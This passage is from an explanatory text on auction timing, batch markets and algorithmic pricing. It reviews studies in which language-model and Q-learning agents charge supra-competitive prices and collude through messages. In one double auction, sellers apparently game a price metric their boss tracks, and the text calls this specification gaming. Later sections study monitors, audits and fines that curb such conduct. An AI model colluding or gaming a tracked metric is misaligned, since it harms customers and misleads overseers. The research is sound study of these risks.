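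An experimenter could also make late bidding more expensive. Amazon sellers could offer the first bidder a 10% discount if that bidder won. Suppose an agent values an item at $60, and its rival has already committed to bidding $50 on the second day. With a hard close and a $1 increment, the agent wins for $51 no matter when it bids, but it saves $5.10 by bidding first. If it still waits until the last day, it is probably repeating what people do on eBay.

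The experiment could also move the bidding deadline. If the auction runs for ten days but accepts no new maximum bids after day six, the last chance to bid without rivals responding comes on day six. An agent that had worked out the reason for sniping would shift its bids to that day. Removing the words "eBay" and "auction" would also help, although a model might recognise the game from its rules.

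The answer affects where to expect sniping. An agent that repeats human habits will snipe in markets that resemble the ones people have written about, while an agent that can work out the value of moving last may also snipe in a market with new rules. Duffy and Ünver's agents found that value without human text, but this doesn't show that GPT-4o did. Newer models may behave differently. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, bid almost exactly as theory predicts in the sealed-bid auctions where bidders knew their own values, but it wasn't part of the closing-rule test.

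### Collecting orders into batches

Ockenfels and Roth point out that if sniping became widespread enough, eBay would gradually turn into a sealed-bid auction. Some economists want stock exchanges to run sealed-bid auctions many times a second.

Most stock exchanges trade continuously and process orders one at a time as they arrive. Suppose a dealer is offering 100 shares at $10.00 each when news makes them worth $10.10 each. The dealer tries to cancel, and several fast traders try to buy. Whoever reaches the exchange first, even by a tenth of a millisecond, gets the whole $10 difference in value. Firms therefore spend heavily on small gains in speed.

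A frequent batch auction replaces this race with a repeated cycle:

1. The exchange collects orders for a fixed interval, such as 100 milliseconds, without showing them to other traders.
2. At the end of the interval, it adds up how many shares people would buy and sell at each price.
3. It picks the price at which the most shares can trade.
4. Everyone who trades gets that price, and unfilled orders can stay for the next batch.

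Suppose a batch contains these orders, each for 100 shares:

| Buyers will pay up to | Sellers will accept at least |
|---|---|
| $10.05 | $10.00 |
| $10.03 | $10.02 |
| $10.01 | $10.04 |

At either $10.02 or $10.03, two buyers and two sellers can trade a total of 200 shares. This exchange picks the lower price when there is a choice, so the buyers who offered $10.05 and $10.03 both pay $10.02, regardless of which of them sent an order first.

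If news arrives during the interval, the dealer usually has time to cancel. If the dealer is too slow, the fast traders have to outbid each other for the 100 shares. Their bids push the clearing price towards $10.10, and most of the $10 goes to the dealer.

Wah, Hurd and Wellman describe several proposals of this kind in *Strategic Market Choice*. One is by Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), who argue that batching could end the race by making very small speed advantages less valuable.

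A fast trader's lead is less valuable in a market that clears at fixed intervals than in a continuous one. Let T be the length of the interval and d the lead. If news arrives with more than d left before the clearing, both the fast trader and the slow one can respond in time. If news is equally likely at any moment, it arrives in the last d of the interval, when the lead matters, in a share d/T of cases. A lead of 0.1 milliseconds matters in 0.1% of cases with a 100-millisecond interval and 10% with a 1-millisecond interval, compared with every case in a continuous market.

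The same formula gives a worse result for much slower traders. Someone who reacts 50 milliseconds after the fastest firms would miss the clearing half the time. The formula also assumes that news arrives at times unrelated to the clearing schedule. But a trader who can move the price on another exchange could do so just before the clearing, when only the fastest firms can respond.

Some critics expect batching to start a new race to place the first order of each interval. Wah and colleagues reply that the exchange does not need to favour early orders. They add that traders seldom tie at the clearing price if prices are fine-grained. A coarse tick would make ties more common, so an exchange that uses one has to be more careful about how it breaks them, because filling tied orders by time of arrival would make speed matter again.

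### What a batch leaves to exploit

A trader who waits until the end of a batch interval can use more information. An order sent at the start of a 100-millisecond interval and left unchanged will have a price up to 100 milliseconds out of date when the batch clears. Waiting is therefore better for a trader who is slow to revise orders or has to pay to cancel them, but a trader who can cancel and replace orders freely loses nothing by starting early.

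Waiting also hides information if other traders can see orders before the clearing. Ockenfels and Roth describe a model by Bajari and Hortaçsu in which all bidders are unsure what an item is worth and last-second bids never fail. In equilibrium, the bidders all bid at the very end, so that nobody learns from anyone else's bid. They choose their timing, but the equilibrium is calculated, so it doesn't show whether a learning agent would find it. The sealed batch described above removes this reason to wait, because orders stay hidden whenever they arrive.

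Traders can also target the clearing price. Suppose a trader adds an order to the batch in the table, to buy 200 shares at up to $10.05. Now 300 shares can trade at $10.04, more than at any lower price, so the clearing price rises from $10.02 to $10.04. If the shares are worth $10.02, the trader overpays by $4. But if they also hold a contract that pays the clearing price on 10,000 shares, the higher price earns them $200 on it.

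The benchmark manipulator described earlier profited in the same way, but here the deadline can make manipulation easier. In an auction that shows a provisional price as orders come in, sellers who see $10.04 may offer more shares and push the price back down. If the order arrives just before the clearing, they have no time to respond. The last-second timing would then be boundary exploitation, because it would change if the clearing time changed.

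### Can trading agents choose when to act?

An agent can learn to exploit a deadline only if timing is among its choices, and experimenters often fix the timing in advance.

In a simulation by Wah and colleagues, 21 fast and 21 slow traders each choose between a continuous market and one that clears every 100 time steps, and decide how much profit to demand on each trade. Fast traders return to the market twice as often as slow ones, so they can trade against slow traders' outdated orders. Wah and colleagues simulated many combinations of strategies and looked for Nash equilibria among them.

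Wah and colleagues tested four environments and found in each an equilibrium in which everyone uses the batch market. In three of them, they also found one in which everyone uses the continuous market. Slow traders did better on average in the batch equilibria. In one environment, slow traders earned 6,353 in total in the batch market and 5,887 in the continuous market, while fast traders earned 14,697 in the batch market and 15,355 in the continuous market. Fast traders went to whichever market most slow traders chose. When the batch market had plenty of other orders, the researchers found no equilibrium in which everyone used the continuous market.

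But these traders arrive at random times and can't decide to wait, so the simulation rules out sniping by assumption. Wah and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed clearing time leaves a small window for sniping, and argue that a random clearing time would only spread the same advantage over the whole interval. Their results are good evidence that batching can protect slow traders from outdated prices, but they can't show how much of that protection would remain if fast traders learned to time their orders.

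In a stock exchange's closing auction, the interval lasts minutes rather than milliseconds. Graf and Mastrolia (2026), in *Learning Market Making with Closing Auctions*, trained a deep Q-learning agent to sell shares during the day and offer the rest in the closing auction. At preset times, the agent sees the orders others have placed and can submit an order, pay a fee to cancel an earlier one, or wait. It therefore has some control over its timing.

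The model also prevents the other traders from changing their orders after this agent's final decision time, while the agent can still cancel and send a last order. No real exchange would give one trader that privilege, so any profit that depends on it is an artefact of the simulation.

Graf and Mastrolia report that their agent benefits from anticipating the auction, with both simulated prices and past prices of S&P 500 shares. The agent may have learned to exploit the deadline, but the benefit could also come from planning how many shares to keep for the auction. Letting the other traders respond to the agent's final order would separate the two explanations, because a sharp fall in profit would show that the profit came from moving last.

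Blockchains also process transactions in batches, called blocks, and on some of them a new block appears several times a second. Traders may bid to have their transactions placed first in the next block. They face the same trade-off as an eBay sniper, since a later bid can use newer prices but is more likely to miss the cut-off. Suppose a trader faces these odds:

| Bid sent before the cut-off | Chance of arriving | Profit if it arrives | Average profit |
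|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 99% | $10 | $9.90 |
| 25 ms | 95% | $11 | $10.45 |
| 10 ms | 80% | $12 | $9.60 |

The best moment to bid is 25 milliseconds before the cut-off, and it would move if the cut-off moved. A reinforcement-learning agent could find this moment by trial and error if it could choose when to bid. An agent that always bids 50 milliseconds before the cut-off would never find it.

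Such fast auctions also remove one obstacle to learning, which is the time it takes. The two million rounds of practice would take centuries at one price change an hour, but less than six days at four blocks a second.

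## High prices set by language-model agents

Q-learning agents' high prices could result from their coarse price grid or from incomplete learning. A language-model agent can name any price and needs no practice in the market, so if it also charges high prices, they must have another cause.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two language-model agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues designed. As in Garra's copy of the experiment, each agent reads the last 100 periods and its own notes, then sets a price. The history shows prices to two decimals, so the agents effectively work in cents. With a unit cost of $1, this gives them about 45 prices between the Nash price and the monopoly price, compared with 11 on the 15-price grid. Steps that small can shift the one-shot equilibrium by only about a cent.

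Fish and colleagues first tested five models as a seller with no competitor. Each model had to find the monopoly price by experimenting, because the agents never see the demand formula. Only GPT-4 found that price in all three of its runs, so the researchers used it for the main experiment.

### Two wordings of the same goal

Both versions of the instructions make long-run profit the top priority and tell the agent to explore. The cautious version adds that the agent "should not take actions which undermine profitability". The exploratory version invites risky or aggressive experiments and mentions that a seller usually sells more when it charges less than its competitor.

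Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times for 300 periods and averaged prices over the last 50. Agents with the exploratory prompt charged 1.689 on average, which gives a price index of 0.48. Agents with the cautious prompt charged significantly more, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.925, and earned close to monopoly profits. The hint about lower prices probably gave the exploratory agents no new information, since cautious agents answered yes all 20 times when asked whether undercutting sells more. In the first-price auctions, a reminder that paying less means a higher profit led to low bids.

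In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the cautious version with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, an index of 0.70, but the average profit gave an index of only 0.43. Two firms that both charged 1.79 throughout would have a profit index of about 0.89, so prices must have varied a lot between runs, firms or periods.

### Why the agents avoid price cuts

The agents' written plans offer some clues about their pricing, though a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its price. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the plans mention a price war, and Fish and colleagues classify 221 of these as being about avoiding one. About 60% of those came from agents with the cautious prompt.

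To test whether an agent's written plan affects its price, Fish and colleagues went back to an early period of a finished run, replaced the plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, deleted the agent's other notes and let it choose again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Deleting the notes can't explain both changes, so the content of the plan affects the price, but the effect is modest. Agents with the exploratory prompt raised their prices by 0.058, about a quarter of the 0.216 by which they had exceeded the Nash price.

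Fish and colleagues also measured how strongly agents follow each other's prices. With the cautious prompt, a 10-cent cut by one firm is followed by a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next period, and about half of that carries over to the period after. With the exploratory prompt, the response is about 0.2 cents. The researchers interpret this pattern as reward and punishment.

However, the measured response is too weak to deter a price cut. Suppose both firms charge 1.80 and one drops to 1.70 for a single period. By the demand formula, it gains about 0.029 in that period, and a response of the size measured for cautious agents then costs it only about 0.010 in total. The agents may well be avoiding price wars that their rivals would never have started. But an average can hide harsher reactions to large cuts, and forcing a cut, as Calvano and colleagues did, would be a better test.

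A simpler possibility is that the cautious prompt discourages agents from trying lower prices at all, which would leave them stuck at high prices, like a learner that stops exploring too early. GPT-4 explored well enough as a single seller, but that test used neither of the two prompt endings.

### Changing what the agents see

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of a price grid. They started from a close copy of the cautious agents, running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, changed one or more features at a time, and ran each version five times. The table gives the price version of the collusion index at the end of the runs.

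| Version | Collusion index |
|---|---|
| Any price, full history, rival's price visible | 0.97 |
| Only 21 prices allowed | 1.09 |
| Rival's price hidden | 0.56 |
| History summarised by price | 0.53 |
| Rival's price hidden and history summarised | 0.31 |
| Both, and the model sets odds for 21 prices every 50 periods | 0.14 |

The grid made little difference. The agents charged about 1.95 with it and 1.91 without it, a gap of little more than one grid step. The score rose from 0.97 without the grid to 1.09 with it, but part of that rise comes from scoring the grid results against the grid's own benchmarks. Against the benchmarks for free prices, the score with the grid would be about 1.05.

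The information shown to the agents mattered far more. When they saw the full history and the rival's price, at least 96% of their notes discussed the rival's behaviour. When they saw a summary without the rival's price, at most 6% did, and the agents wrote mainly about which of their own prices had earned the most. A short memory didn't have this effect, since agents on the grid that saw only the last five periods scored 1.13. The effect sizes are rough because scores in the runs with hidden rival prices ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93.

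Bichler and colleagues also used a market with identical products, like the kettle market. The cost is 0.10 and customers pay at most 0.36. Agents that could name any price and saw the full history sold at 0.322 on average. Agents that saw only a summary of their own results and assigned probabilities to 21 prices sold at 0.113, one grid step above cost. That price is a one-shot equilibrium, as $11 is for the kettle shops, so the grid accounts for their whole margin. The first group's margin can't come from a grid, because those agents could have undercut each other by any amount.

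### Sellers that differ from each other

Competing firms will often use different software. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests which differences between agents matter in the market of Calvano and colleagues, with ten runs for each pairing. The main agent is a DeepSeek reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, which gives its price as text. Its instructions include a discount factor, set at 0.95 for patient agents and zero for short-sighted ones.

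| Pair of sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 |
| Both patient, one using a smaller model | 1.78 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 |
| Only one sees the other's past prices | 1.58 |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner with a fixed table | 1.51 |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 |

The pairs with a Q-learner never settled within 1,000 periods, so their figures are averages of the lower of the two prices in the last period.

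Agents follow the instruction to ignore the future only roughly. In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted one about 1.60. A seller that cared only about current profit would have charged 1.55, though the short-sighted agent's higher price reduced its profit by just 1%.

Some learning algorithms bring prices down further. Bichler and colleagues paired their free-price agent with full-information regret matching, which calculates what every price would have earned. The agent's index averaged 0.04 over five runs.

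Competing sellers can also use different companies' models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in each market, using cheap versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek with little or no reasoning. The sellers could set any price from 0 to 5 and were given a shortened form of the cautious prompt. Lee ran each of 11 model combinations 20 times, with 200 periods per run.

When all four sellers used the same model, the profit version of the index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini and 0.24 for DeepSeek. GPT sellers earned no more than the Nash profit because their prices drifted above the monopoly level, higher than a cartel would choose, and drove customers away.

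Mixing models did not lower the index on average. Mixed markets that included Gemini, which opened with the highest prices, scored higher than single-model markets of the same models. Those that included Claude scored lower, because Claude opened with lower prices and followed its rivals' price cuts. Only the market with one seller per model scored significantly below the average single-model market.

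The seller that raised the price earned less than those that followed. Among the three models that made extra profit, DeepSeek earned the most in mixed markets and Gemini the least. The others charged a few cents less than Gemini, which responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. This low response rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that punishment keeps the price high. When all four sellers charge the monopoly price, one that cuts to 1.50 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 if nobody responds.

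### Why the results disagree

Fish and colleagues describe high prices as robust, while Keppo and colleagues call them fragile. The number of sellers explains less of this disagreement than Keppo and colleagues' figures suggest. They report prices 36% above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, but they measure all of these against 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. Adding sellers lowers the Nash price, so these percentages understate the markups. The table uses benchmarks recalculated from the demand formula.

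| Sellers | Average price | Nash price | Monopoly price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

On this basis, five sellers still charge about 15% more than the Nash price. The true figure is probably higher, because this group's prices never settled and the 1.51 is an average of the lowest price in the last period. Adding sellers beyond three lowers prices, but five sellers are not enough to bring them down to the Nash price.

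The choice of model matters more. Using DeepSeek-V3.1 with the original prompts, Garra found that prices were above the Nash level in 16 of 21 runs with the cautious prompt, but above the monopoly level in only one. With the exploratory prompt, the average price was below the Nash level. The gap between the prompts therefore remained with the new model, but the exploratory prompt no longer led to high prices. Results can also differ between models from the same company. Keppo and colleagues and Lee all used DeepSeek models but got quite different results, though their models also differed in how much they reasoned and how many rivals they faced.

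The studies' findings on patience also differ, probably because of wording. Fish and colleagues told some agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. These agents' average price was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 without that instruction, and their plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often. Keppo and colleagues instead used a discount factor of zero, which gives an agent no reason to care about a future price war.

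As a single seller, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it had notes from earlier periods, but in 6 of 12 without them. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that when an agent has a rival, the form of its record of earlier periods matters more than the length.

High prices are therefore most reliable when both sellers run a capable model, have instructions that stress long-run profit, and can see each other's past prices. Removing one of these conditions often lowers prices substantially, but seldom to the Nash level.

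### Sellers that can talk to each other

The agents discussed so far could communicate only through prices, but Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, let them send messages. In a double auction, buyers submit bids and sellers submit asking prices. Five buyers each value one lot of metal at $100, and five sellers each value one at $80. In each of 30 rounds, the market matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each matched pair trades halfway between their bid and ask. Agrawal and colleagues take $90 as the competitive price. All the agents use language models, mainly GPT-4.1.

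| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the boss | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Messages led sellers to ask for higher and more similar prices. The effect on trade prices is less certain, because the 95% interval with messages, $88.06 to $92.87, overlaps the interval without them. Sellers also seem to have earned less when they could exchange messages, though these intervals overlap as well.

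Under oversight, another model read the messages, and the sellers were threatened in their instructions with losing their licences for collusion. This lowered the trade price to roughly its level without messages, but had almost no effect once the agents received a message from the chief executive threatening to shut down those with poor profit margins.

That message also told sellers that management was tracking their average trade price. An agent can raise this average by refusing low-priced trades, even if it earns less in total. Sellers appear to have made roughly 23 of 150 possible trades under pressure, compared with 43 without it, based on dividing total profit by profit per trade. So part of the result looks like specification gaming, in which sellers raised their average price at the expense of profit.

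### Warnings, damages and an extra seller

Garra tried three remedies on the DeepSeek-V3.1 agents. The first, a warning in the prompt, lowered prices but left them above the Nash level. The second subtracted expected damages from the firms' profits, following a model by Harrington in which damages grow with the overcharge. This brought prices with the cautious prompt close to the Nash price and removed the significant gap between the prompts. In Harrington's model, a fixed fine would not change the price a cartel eventually settles on, because the fine is the same however much the cartel charges.

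The third remedy, an extra seller called a random entrant, had the largest effect and pushed prices below the Nash level for the new market. Customers benefit, but the low prices may not last. Each firm could then earn more by raising its price, so its owner would have a reason to change the prompt or the model.

Lee describes a similar comparison by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which agents chose quantities instead of prices. Outside enforcement reduced collusion, but a ban written into the prompt did not. Keppo and colleagues, however, report that GPT-5-mini agents do respond to instructions to avoid collusion. Still, a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to write such instructions. None of Garra's remedies involves retraining the model.

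### Ticks, deadlines and round numbers

None of these six studies varies a market's tick, a threshold or a deadline. Bichler and colleagues come closest with their 21-price grid, but they compare it only with freely chosen prices. The six studies therefore provide good evidence that high prices can arise without a coarse grid, but little evidence about whether language-model agents exploit the steps in a market's rules.

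One of Bichler and colleagues' runs with identical products suggests that the agents can use small price steps. An agent that could name any price stayed at the 0.36 ceiling for the last 100 periods. Its rival, which was limited to a price grid, matched that price two thirds of the time. In the other periods it charged one grid step less and won every customer. The rival earned 66% of the profit. With a finer grid, it could have cut its price by less each time, but a single run can't show whether it would have.

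Agrawal and colleagues mention that when a seller in the double auction cuts its asking price by one cent, it may be signaling that it wants to cooperate. The cut also moves the seller ahead of others asking a cent more, because the market fills the lowest asks first. A larger tick would make the signal more expensive, so changing the tick could help distinguish a signal from ordinary undercutting.

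Agents might also settle on round numbers because they have read so many prices in their training text. Fish and colleagues' design could reveal this. They multiplied all money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, because a language model may not treat these as the same problem. An agent that prefers whole dollars might charge $18 when amounts are multiplied by 10 and $6 when they are multiplied by 3.2, which convert to 1.80 and 1.875 in the original units. But they average the three versions together, which hides any such difference.

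In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, the average price with three sellers was $2.00, which is exactly the monopoly price under the demand formula. But it may instead reflect a preference for round numbers. Raising the unit cost from $1.00 to $1.07 and the products' quality by the same amount would help distinguish the two explanations, because the monopoly price would move to $2.07, while an agent that favored round numbers might stay at $2.00.

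## Testing and supervising agents before and after they enter a market

Nearly all the learning agents described so far traded in simulations. The best evidence from a live market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software that learns from data became widely available in 2017. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to the authorities in real time, so researchers could follow each station's prices for years.

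Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which fuel stations used pricing software, so they looked for stations whose pricing changed abruptly. Two of the researchers describe the final method in Clark and Ershov (2023), *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. It uses four markers: how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, how strongly it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these shifted within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

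Stations that adopt the software may also have better managers, which could raise their margins anyway. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign that headquarters supported the software, because headquarters shouldn't base that decision on one station's circumstances. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average, but not at stations without a local competitor. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40%.

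The average rise depends on how one identifies adopters. An earlier version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used three markers and found adopters at about 30% of stations, with an average rise of 9%. It reported a 38% rise in two-station areas where both stations adopted, while Bichler and colleagues quote 28% from the same research. The contrast between areas where every station adopted and areas where only some did is more reliable than the average.

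It is harder to tell why margins rose. In the 2021 version, they started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Stations also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Agents that slowly learn to punish undercutting would behave like this, but software with a fixed rule to match every cut would also make undercutting pointless. The year's delay counts against a fixed rule, unless managers handed over control gradually.

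Fast responses are not unique to learning software. In *Pricing Algorithms*, Friberg (2025) knew which Swedish stations used which program. Three of the four major chains used rule-based software from outside suppliers, and algorithms seemed to respond to price cuts faster than people did. Only a few stations used AI, and their margins were slightly lower on average.

A station that cares only about today's profit will also follow a rival's price cut part of the way, because its own best price has fallen. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that such a firm in the market of Calvano and colleagues matches 29% to 44% of a rival's cut. Distinguishing this from punishment would require forcing a price cut and measuring the response, but the petrol researchers could only observe the prices stations chose.

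### One agent, five tests

A firm that holds a copy of its agent can make changes and see how it responds. Suppose a firm wants to sell kettles on a wholesale marketplace that collects sellers' prices and fills orders once a minute. The tick is 10 cents. The firm has trained a Q-learning agent in a simulator against one other learner, and the agent earns $1,000 a day there. A seller charging the one-shot Nash price would earn $400. The table shows how the agent does under four cumulative changes. All the figures are invented.

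| Change | Daily profit |
|---|---|
| None | $1,000 |
| Simulator's time step cut from a second to a millisecond | $850 |
| Clearing time made unpredictable | $750 |
| Agent's price list refined from 50-cent to 10-cent steps | $600 |
| Training partner replaced by strangers | $450 |

The simulator's one-second time step prevented the rival from responding to a price sent in the last second. When a shorter step allowed it to respond, the profit fell from $1,000 to $850, so $150 of the original profit was a simulation artefact. If the profit had stayed at $1,000, the firm could have ruled out the time step as a source of the profit, but not other flaws, such as how the simulator fills orders. This test comes first because the others run in the same simulator.

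The firm next tests why the agent sends its price two seconds before each clearing. It moves the clearing from the start of the minute to 15 seconds past and retrains the agent, whose prices now also arrive 15 seconds later. The agent is therefore timing its prices to the clearing. If it had kept sending them at the old time, it would have had some other reason. To measure what the timing earns, the firm makes the clearing time random, and the agent's profit falls by another $100. Unlike the first $150, this money would have been available in the live market.

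With a language-model agent, the firm could skip the retraining, change the text of the rules and see whether the agent adapts straight away.

When the firm refines the price list, it also lengthens training so that each table entry gets as many tries as before. In the grid experiments, finer grids also meant less practice, which made the results hard to interpret. Profit falls by $150 with the finer list, so the high price depended partly on the coarse one. Profit also falls when the agent is matched with strangers, which means that it had mostly learned one partner's habits, as in the re-matching experiments. A high price that survived both changes would be more worrying for customers, because the agent could also charge it in other markets.

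Testing in a different order could divide the $550 differently. For example, a finer price list might also weaken the agent's tie to its partner.

The fifth test returns to the original partner and asks how much the agent could gain from its best possible deviation. The firm freezes the partner's table, as in the earlier experiment. If b(s) is the partner's reply in state s, and V(s) is the most that anyone could earn against it from there on, then

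V(s) = max over a of [π(a, b(s)) + δ × V(s′)]

where a is the price charged, and π, δ and s′ mean the same as in the Q-learning formula. The firm starts with zero for every V and recalculates them all repeatedly. With δ = 0.95, each pass removes at least 5% of the remaining error, so a few hundred passes are enough.

If the agent earns close to V, and its partner does too, their prices are an equilibrium of the repeated game. The firm would then have to check whether threats sustain those prices. If the agent could earn 12% more, it hasn't learned to compete against this partner, and a better program could take its customers.

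### Forcing a price cut on a language model

This calculation needs a short list of states, but a language-model agent's state includes its notes and the price history, so there are too many possible states to list. Tran and Yu instead copy a running market, including the agents' notes and the random numbers behind their later choices. In the copy, they force one seller to cut its price for one period, then compare the two markets. If both sellers charged 1.81 and the forced price is 1.63, a rival that drops to 1.63 in the copy but stays at 1.81 in the original has matched the cut in full.

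The method works best when testers run the model on their own machines. Without a forced cut, copies on the researchers' machines gave identical answers in 94% to 98% of calls. Models reached through OpenAI's service gave identical answers in only 23% to 45% of calls, so those tests are noisier.

Tran and Yu used it on small language models trained against one of two scripted rivals. One rival copied the agent's last price, and the other kept undercutting unless the agent started a price war. In the main runs, both kinds of agent charged about twice their cost when paired with copies of themselves, and earned about 1.5 times the Nash profit. But agents trained against the copying rival ignored a 10% price cut, so the firm that cut gained 0.39 of a period's Nash profit. Agents trained against the undercutter matched the cut in full, and the firm that cut lost 0.18 of a period's Nash profit.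 A regulator who saw only prices and profits before the cut could not have told the two pairs apart. However, only four of nine training runs against the undercutter produced pairs that made a 10% cut unprofitable.

Tran and Yu also tested agents that had no reason to collude. One model, told to care only about the current period, still tended to charge more after its rival had charged more. Fish and colleagues had read that pattern as evidence of punishment.

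Another check multiplies all money amounts by ten. The equilibrium price rises in proportion, but an agent that prices by habit may not adjust. One trained agent charged half a unit above cost, very near the Nash markup of 0.47, and so appeared to compete well. After the change it still added half a unit, although the Nash markup had risen to 4.7.

### Audits that need only sales data

A regulator often can't copy the agent or the market. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical test on data that sellers' own software collects. An auditor estimates the seller's internal regret, which is the extra profit the seller could have earned by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged that price. A seller with low regret passes because it was already close to its best response.

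The original test required the software to charge every possible price now and then, so the auditor could estimate how much the seller would have sold at each one. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop this requirement. For prices the seller never charged, they assume the highest regret consistent with the data.

The auditor also needs to know the seller's costs. Suppose both kettle shops charge $15 and prices must be in whole dollars. If a kettle costs them $10, each shop would have earned more by charging $14, so both fail the audit. If a shop persuades the auditor that a kettle costs it $13, it appears to earn $100 at either price and passes. With one-cent ticks, it would have to claim a cost of $14.98, which is much harder to believe. Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness with Q-learning agents, which failed when the auditor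 knew the cost range precisely and passed when the range was too wide.

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) proposes legally requiring low regret of this kind, because a regulator could check it without seeing source code. But a pair of sellers at the higher-priced of two one-shot equilibria would meet this requirement. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes sellers whose prices each look competitive on their own but who earn extra profit from how their prices move together. Tests of price levels can't detect this, and the regret audits tried in the paper didn't distinguish it from honest competition either.

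### Learning rules with a guarantee

A firm could choose a learning method that provably avoids high prices instead of testing for them. Nisan and Zerah (2026) define a broad class of such methods in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*. In the long run, a domination-avoiding agent almost never chooses an action if some other action would have earned more in nearly every past round.

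In the market of Calvano and colleagues, this is enough to bring prices down. The highest price on their grid is about 1.97. Even against a rival charging that much, the best reply is about 1.68, so charging more than 1.68 earns less than charging 1.68 whatever the rival does. Both agents eventually stop charging more than that. Against a rival that never exceeds 1.68, the best reply is at most 1.56, so the agents stop charging prices between 1.56 and 1.68 too. The ceiling then falls to 1.51, to 1.49 and on towards the Nash price of 1.473. The same argument rules out prices that are too low.

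On a price grid, the process stops slightly early. Nisan and Zerah prove that if neighbouring prices are at most ε apart, two domination-avoiding agents end up within 2ε of the Nash price in almost every round. On the 15-price grid, prices can therefore be as high as about 1.55, a price index of 0.17. With one-cent steps, the index can be at most about 0.04. The theorem covers only two sellers with the same costs and quality, and it doesn't establish how long the agents take to reach these prices.

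Exp3 and all methods with no internal regret belong to this class. Giving an agent a memory of past prices doesn't by itself remove it from the class. Q-learning falls outside because it weighs future profit, so it may keep passing up a price cut that would raise its profit today.

A weaker and more common property, doing at least as well as the best single fixed price, is not enough to keep prices down. Nisan and Zerah construct agents that have this property and still reach arbitrarily high prices in a market where customers must buy from one of two sellers.

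*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* proves a related result for mean-based methods. These methods, which include Exp3, almost never choose an action whose average past profit is clearly lower than another's. Under three standard models of demand, symmetric sellers that use them settle at or next to the Nash price. Several other simple methods did the same in the paper's experiments. UCB kept prices high when every seller ran the same version, but this effect was much weaker with more than three sellers and disappeared when different methods competed.

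These guarantees hold when every seller uses a suitable method. Hartline and colleagues show that a strategic seller can lead a mean-based learner into keeping prices above the competitive level a substantial share of the time, and that both sellers profit. So installing Exp3 does not make a firm's market competitive if its rival plans ahead. Firms also have a reason to prefer patient software, which can earn more over time. Neither proof covers a language model told to maximise long-run profit.

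Regulators could instead restrict the information the software receives. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) finds that when firms change prices at different times, collusion depends strongly on the information the algorithms use. This is consistent with the finding that language-model agents charged lower prices when they had no access to their rival's prices.

### Fines, warnings and what agents copy

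Tests before launch can miss behaviour that develops later, so some researchers have tried supervising agents while they trade. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents decide how much of two products to make. Prices fall as total output rises, so the agents can profit if each makes one product and leaves the other to its rival.

The experiment compared no rules, a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and a published set of penalties. In the third condition, a program with fixed thresholds checked for signs of market division, such as one firm dominating a product. An offending firm received a warning, then a fine of 35% to 100% of its profit for the round, and then a suspension. It could also earn back its good standing. Each condition had 90 runs across six combinations of models.

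| Rules | Runs with severe market division |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written ban only | 44% |
| Published penalties | 6% |

The difference between the first two rows is small enough to be due to chance. The penalties worked by being imposed, with 427 fines and 12 suspensions across the 90 runs and at least one sanction in 81 of them. In principle, a profit-seeking firm stops colluding if the chance of a penalty times its size is at least as large as the gain from colluding. If market division earns an extra $100 and the monitor catches it a quarter of the time, the penalty has to be at least $400.

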